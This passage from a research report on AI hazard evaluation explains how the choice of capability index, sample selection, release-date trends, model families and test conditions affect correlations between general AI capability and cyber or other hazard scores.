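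Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to four tests, including SCONE-bench. Correcting SCONE-bench might reduce the lead but would probably not remove it, given the gaps on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. UK AISI's time horizons also support a jump, though not one unique to Anthropic, since UK AISI reports that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its earlier trends.

Mythos Preview's lead is clearest in exploiting known flaws, which most of the Cyber ECI's benchmarks measure. Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding new ones. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organizations were 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A Cyber ECI built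 mainly from tests of finding new flaws might therefore show a smaller lead.

A lead in hacking does not by itself make a model unusually dangerous for its general capability, which may have jumped as well. Whether the lead looks exceptional can depend on which index is used to measure general capability. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's version of the ECI puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the general trend for Anthropic's own models. If that is right, its seven-month lead in hacking is about what its general capability would predict. The blog estimates that on Epoch AI's own version of the index, the general lead is only one or two months, which would leave about five months of the hacking lead unexplained.

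### Claude models, coding and mathematics

Epoch AI found that Claude models tend to score above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within 1 point of their general ECI in that subject.

This pattern affects how dangerous a Claude model appears. Suppose two hypothetical models both have a Cyber ECI of 162, but one has Claude's profile and the other has the opposite profile. If we expect each model's Cyber ECI to equal its index value, the residuals are as follows.

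| Index | Claude-like model: index value | Residual | Opposite model: index value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding-heavy | 163 | −1 | 157 | +5 |
| General | 160 | +2 | 160 | +2 |
| Mathematics-heavy | 157 | +5 | 163 | −1 |

A coding-heavy index makes the Claude-like model look slightly less capable of hacking than expected, while a mathematics-heavy index makes it look suspiciously good at it. The opposite is true of the other model.

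A mathematics-heavy index should have little effect for Claude models if their mathematics and general scores stay within 1 point of each other. A coding-heavy index could still make a difference. In September, Claude Fable 5.1's software ECI was 3 points above its general ECI, so using the software index instead would lower its cyber residual by 3 points.

The right index depends on what a researcher wants to know. A general index is better for finding out whether a model can do more damage than others of similar overall ability. A coding-heavy index is better for finding out whether a developer has trained a model specifically for hacking, because the index accounts for the part of hacking skill that comes from ordinary programming.

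### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

Open-weight models trail closed models by different amounts on the two indices. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months on the general ECI. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the Cyber ECI, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier in hacking. The larger lag may not be specific to hacking, because the analyses are nearly five months apart and the second uses a single model rather than an average.

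Some developers deliberately limit their models' hacking skill. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to release the weights. Constantin reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

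Filtering the new training material reduced the gain in hacking skill by about a quarter. In logits, the unfiltered version gained 2.9 over Kimi K3, and the released model gained 2.1. One likely reason the filtering didn't remove more is that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, and filtering the new material would not erase what K3 had already learned. The new model is also strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

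An index that includes hacking tests would partly hide the effect of the filtering. Suppose the index is the average of five tests, one of them Moonshot's hacking test, and the cuts leave the other four scores unchanged. The hacking score falls by 9.5 points, so the index falls by 9.5 / 5 = 1.9. If each point on the index predicts one point of hazard, the predicted hazard score also falls by 1.9, and the residual falls by only 7.6. The index has hidden a fifth of the reduction. In general, the hidden share is

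hidden share = weight of the hacking test in the index × slope of the fitted line.

If each index point predicted two points of hazard, two-fifths of the reduction would not show up in the residual. If each index point predicted one point of hazard and the index averaged eight tests, including two hacking tests, as in CAISI's table, a quarter of the reduction would not show up when both hacking scores fell equally. With one hacking test among 40, the share would be 2.5%.

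Removing the hacking tests from the index solves this problem only if the filtering leaves other skills intact. If the filtering also made the model a worse programmer, lower coding scores would reduce the index and hide part of the reduction in hacking ability in the same way. The clearest comparison is to test the filtered and unfiltered versions on an index with no cybersecurity benchmarks, then compare their hacking scores directly. If the index values match, the 9.5-point difference in hacking scores is a reduction in the hazard alone.

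## How each index selects and spaces the models

An index can include only models for which the required data is available, so a study can lose some of its models when benchmarks are removed from an index, and usually does when it switches to another index. Each index also spaces models differently. A change in either the set of models or their spacing can change the correlation with hazard, even if two indices would rank the same models in the same order.

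### Which models each index covers

| Index | What a model needs | Models most often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | published or estimable training details | recent closed models |
| Release date | a public release date | almost none |
| One benchmark | a score on that test | new models, once developers stop reporting the test |
| PC-1 | scores on nearly all the benchmarks | models that few people have tested |
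| ECI | at least four informative scores | small models, and any from before 2023 |
| Elo | access for public voters | unreleased and restricted models |

Compute favors open models, whereas the ECI leans toward frontier models. Epoch AI concentrates on models that may be at the frontier, according to its *FAQ*, and its coverage of smaller models is patchier, according to a reply under its launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. Elo, which relies on public votes, can miss the models that matter most to a hazard study. For example, the public could not vote on Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners.

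PC-1 usually excludes the most models. On the leaderboard that Zhu used, 513 of the 548 configurations had a GPQA Diamond score, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Requiring one more test, MMMU-Pro, would have left at most 66. Zhu had compute figures for 58. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found scores on both SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 frontier models, but only nine of those also had one on Humanity's Last Exam.

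The ECI covers more models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a list generated from the index's settings, contains 264 models and 59 benchmarks, although its overview gives 41 benchmarks. The list includes Cybench and ExploitBench, so an analyst who removes them for a hacking study may lose some of those models.

### Comparing indices on a common set

In the Cybench data from Pimpale and colleagues, adding three models changed a correlation more than switching indices did. To separate the two effects, an analyst should calculate all the correlations using only the models that have a value on every index. To test the gap between two correlations, the analyst draws models at random with replacement, recalculates both correlations on the same draw, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval for the gap.

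The common set can be unusual, though, because it contains only thoroughly tested models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, using a public leaderboard of open models. The Spearman correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 among the 188 models with published scores for every part of the tests, a group that overrepresents well-known models.

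Sha and Zhao attribute this reversal largely to differences in model size, but after they adjusted for size, the correlation was still +0.32 in the full population and −0.63 in the subset. Something else about the models with complete scores, perhaps how their developers trained them, must explain most of the difference.

A common set of models can therefore show whether two indices disagree, but it may give a poor estimate of how strong the link is among models in general. A study should also report each index's correlation with hazard scores on the largest sample that index covers, and the number of models in that sample.

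### Range restriction

A correlation also depends on how much the models in the sample differ. Let r be the correlation across the full range of models, and let u be the standard deviation of the index in a narrower sample divided by its standard deviation in the full range. The correlation in the narrower sample is

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

If r is 0.9 and the spread shrinks to 30% of its original size, the correlation falls to 0.27 / √(1 + 0.81 × (0.09 − 1)) = 0.27 / 0.513, or about 0.53. Each point on the index still predicts the same rise in hazard, but the correlation is lower because the models differ by fewer points while the scatter around the line is unchanged.

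*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics text, tests this on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT. Their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores is 51% of that in the full group, and the correlation is 0.43, compared with the 0.41 that the formula predicts.

The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* range from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest open models of its time. In that sample, biology hazard scores correlated with PC-1 at 0.875. For similar models with 30% of the spread in PC-1 scores, the range-restriction formula would give a correlation of about 0.48. This figure is rough because the formula is for Pearson correlations and Ren and colleagues used Spearman. A study of frontier models could easily have a spread that narrow, so a correlation near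 0.5 there would not contradict the *Safetywashing* result.

Range restriction can also make one index look better than another. Suppose two indices correlate with hazard at 0.9 across the full range of models, but one covers only models with half the spread. Its measured correlation will be 0.72. The 0.18 difference is about as large as the gaps between PC-1 and compute for jailbreak compliance.

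Testing only the weakest and strongest models has the opposite effect. In an example from *Direct Selection*, this raises the spread to 126% of the original, which would increase a correlation from 0.60 to 0.69.

Psychologists have long known about the problem from entrance exams, which they can usually check only on the applicants who got in. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people it selected. The usual correction, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* sets out, runs the formula backward:

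r = (r′/u) / √(1 − r′² + r′²/u²).

This correction recovers a correlation of 0.9 from 0.53, but it cannot add the information that a narrow sample lacks. With ten frontier models, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.87. Correcting both ends gives an interval from −0.45 to 0.99, which is too wide to be of much use.

The correction also assumes that the relationship is linear, that the scatter around the line is even, and that the sample was selected on the index itself. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes this kind of selection from selection on a third variable, such as popularity or release date, which requires a different correction.

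Frontier models may also differ from weaker ones in ways that a formula cannot capture. Sha and Zhao ranked the models on their leaderboard by average score, divided them into groups of 500, and calculated how many independent dimensions the six benchmarks measured in each group. They found 2.65 dimensions among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. Every group covered a narrow range of average scores, so range restriction alone doesn't explain why the benchmark scores agreed less among the strongest models than in the upper middle. Sha and Zhao suggest that developers at the top trained for different strengths. If closed frontier models show the same pattern, the choice of index will matter more among them than it did in the wide samples of 2024.

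### The shared time trend

Hazard scores and general capability have both risen over time. Any two quantities that do so will correlate across models from different years, whether or not one has anything to do with the other. A partial correlation removes the part that release date can account for:

partial r = (r_HI − r_HD × r_ID) / √((1 − r_HD²)(1 − r_ID²)).

Here r_HI is the correlation between hazard and the index, and r_HD and r_ID are their correlations with release date. Suppose hazard and the index correlate at 0.9, hazard correlates with date at 0.85, and the index correlates with date at 0.9. Date alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 between hazard and the index, which is 0.135 less than 0.9. Dividing 0.135 by the denominator, 0.230, gives a partial correlation of 0.59.

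Controlling for date can lower the correlation even when the whole link is real, so the drop doesn't show that a third of the original link was spurious. Suppose that date affects hazard only through capability, that the index measures capability perfectly, and that capability correlates at 0.9 with both hazard and date. Hazard would then correlate with date at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the partial correlation between hazard and capability would be 0.67. Controlling for date has the same effect here as range restriction, because it leaves only the differences in capability between models of the same age, and their spread is 44% of the original.

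Removing release date is appropriate for testing whether an index adds information beyond date, or for comparing a new model with its contemporaries. But if the question is whether hazards will grow as models improve, removing date discards much of the effect of interest, because most improvement happens over time. Zhu makes a similar argument about benchmarks in general, that newer models come with better data and methods, so the part of their scores that tracks release date includes real progress. When release date is itself the index, removing it leaves no variation in the index to correlate with hazard scores.

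Controlling for release date can also strengthen a correlation. Developers may add stronger refusal training as their models become more capable, which would hold down the hazard scores of newer models. If hazard correlates with the index at 0.3 and with date at 0.1, and the index correlates with date at 0.9, the partial correlation between hazard and the index is 0.48.

The adjustment also usually assumes that progress follows a straight line. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason, so a single line through both groups will fit neither. The adjustment also makes noise a larger share of the variation. If date accounts for 81% of the variation in an index and noise for 5%, noise makes up about a quarter of what remains after the adjustment.

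Small samples make the result very uncertain. Zhu's date adjustment lowered the leading factor's share by about 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. A simpler check is to compare only models released within a few months of one another, although this narrows the range and leaves fewer models.

### Models from the same family

Because models in one family share a training recipe, each additional member provides less new evidence. Suppose a study has n models in families of m, and that differences between families account for a share a of the variation in the index and a share b of the variation in hazard scores. The effective number of independent models is roughly

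n / (1 + (m − 1)ab).

If a and b are both 0.8, 24 models in six families of four are equivalent to about eight independent models. A correlation of 0.7 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.94, instead of the 0.41 to 0.86 expected with 24 independent models. Resampling whole developers, as Wang and colleagues did, accounts for this better because the analyst doesn't need to know a and b.

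Some indices include more near-duplicates than others. A compute sample often contains several sizes of the same open model. The ECI combines a model's reasoning settings into one entry, whereas Zhu's leaderboard lists them separately. Merging those separate entries reduced Zhu's 96 rows to 89 models but raised the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%, so even a few near-duplicates can have a large effect.

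Differences between developers can also hide a link. Across Amin's 34 models, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.72, but the correlation was above 0.87 within each developer that had at least four models. Google's models scored an average of 5.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. Pooling the companies adds these differences to the scatter. The higher correlations within developers partly reflect progress over time, though, since a company's newer models tend to beat its older ones on both tests.

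### Stretching the scale

A Pearson correlation, unlike a Spearman one, depends on how an index spaces the models. Suppose ten models are 5 points apart on the ECI and their hazard scores rise by an equal amount at each step. Both correlations are then 1. Suppose also that the models' time horizons double with every 5 points, from 1 minute to 512 minutes. Using time horizon in place of the ECI lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.80, and taking the logarithm of the time horizon brings it back to 1.

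A gap in the sample can have the opposite effect. For example, nine frontier models might have hazard scores that are unrelated to their index values. Adding an old model that is ten standard deviations below their average on both measures raises the Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.92, but the Spearman correlation only to 0.27. The Pearson figure is correct for those ten models, but it mostly reflects the difference between the old model and the rest.

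Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it treats a swap between neighboring models the same whether they are half a point or 20 points apart. Noise causes many such swaps at the frontier, where the gaps are small. It is worth calculating both the Pearson and Spearman correlations and, if they differ much, looking at the plot before trusting either.

### Hazard tests with a steep response

A hazard score can also rise with capability in a way that neither correlation describes well. The table shows the scores the ECI's formula predicts on two invented hazard tests, each with a difficulty of 160.

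| ECI | Gradual test (slope 0.08) | Steep test (slope 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 17% | 0.03% |
| 150 | 31% | 2% |
| 155 | 40% | 12% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 165 | 60% | 88% |
| 170 | 69% | 98% |

A study of models up to an ECI of 150 would find a clear link on the gradual test and almost none on the steep one. If the steep test had 40 exercises, a model at 150 would solve fewer than one on average, so nearly all the scores would be zero. The score then rises from 12% to 88% over 10 ECI points. At 14 points a year, the frontier would gain those 10 points in less than nine months, and a single new release might gain most of them. The jump would look like a sudden new ability, even though the relationship between capability and hazard had not changed.

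The ECI may also place such a jump too late. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most available scores are still on the flat, low part of the curve. If the same is true of a new hazard test, models will begin to pass it at a lower ECI than the fit predicts. Measuring partial progress through each task can help, because it may separate models that all score zero on complete solutions.

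### Mismatched test conditions

The index value and the hazard score may come from testing the same model under quite different conditions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort. If the hazard test used less reasoning effort or weaker tools, the model will look less hazardous than other models of similar capability.

The error can be large. When GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning effort instead of the standard one, the gap between its actual GPQA Diamond score and the score predicted from Amin's coding trend shifted by 7.8 points. That is nearly as much as the typical gap in Amin's data, 8.2 points, so a change of setting alone could make an ordinary model look unusual.

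Such errors may barely change a correlation. Suppose hazard scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate with an index at 0.9. If weaker tools then lower the scores of a random half of the models by 10 points, the correlation falls only to 0.85. But the typical residual was 6.5 points before the change, so a 10-point loss is enough to make an affected model stand out.

Identical test conditions can still favor some models over others. To keep its cybersecurity time horizons comparable, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives every model a simple set of tools and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, though it allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks. As AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains, recent models gain the most from a larger allowance, so the cap lowers their scores more than those of older models. If the time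 horizons are plotted against an index of best scores, the line will be too shallow at the top. The cap is still justified, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons.

The number of attempts allowed also has a large effect on scores. A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task has an 83% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and a 97% chance in 16. The tests in the Cyber ECI allow between one and 16 attempts. This matters little if every model gets the same number on a given test, because the fit treats a test that allows more attempts as easier. Changing the conditions between models is a bigger problem. For example, OpenAI used one setup of its capture-the-flag test for o3 and earlier models and a revised setup from GPT-5 onward. Epoch AI enters the two as separate benchmarks so that the change of setup isn't treated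 as a change in skill.

Refusals can produce the largest mismatch. If the index uses runs in which a model answered freely, but the hazard test ran with the developer's filters active, a low hazard score may reflect only the filters. That score is useful for estimating what the public could get from the released product, but it is little help in estimating what the model could do for the developer's staff or for someone who got past the filters.

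The best solution is to run the hazard test and the index's benchmarks at the same reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis scores each setting separately, so a researcher who tested a model at medium effort can use the index value for that setting. The published ECI has only one value per model, so researchers who use it should test each model at its strongest setting.
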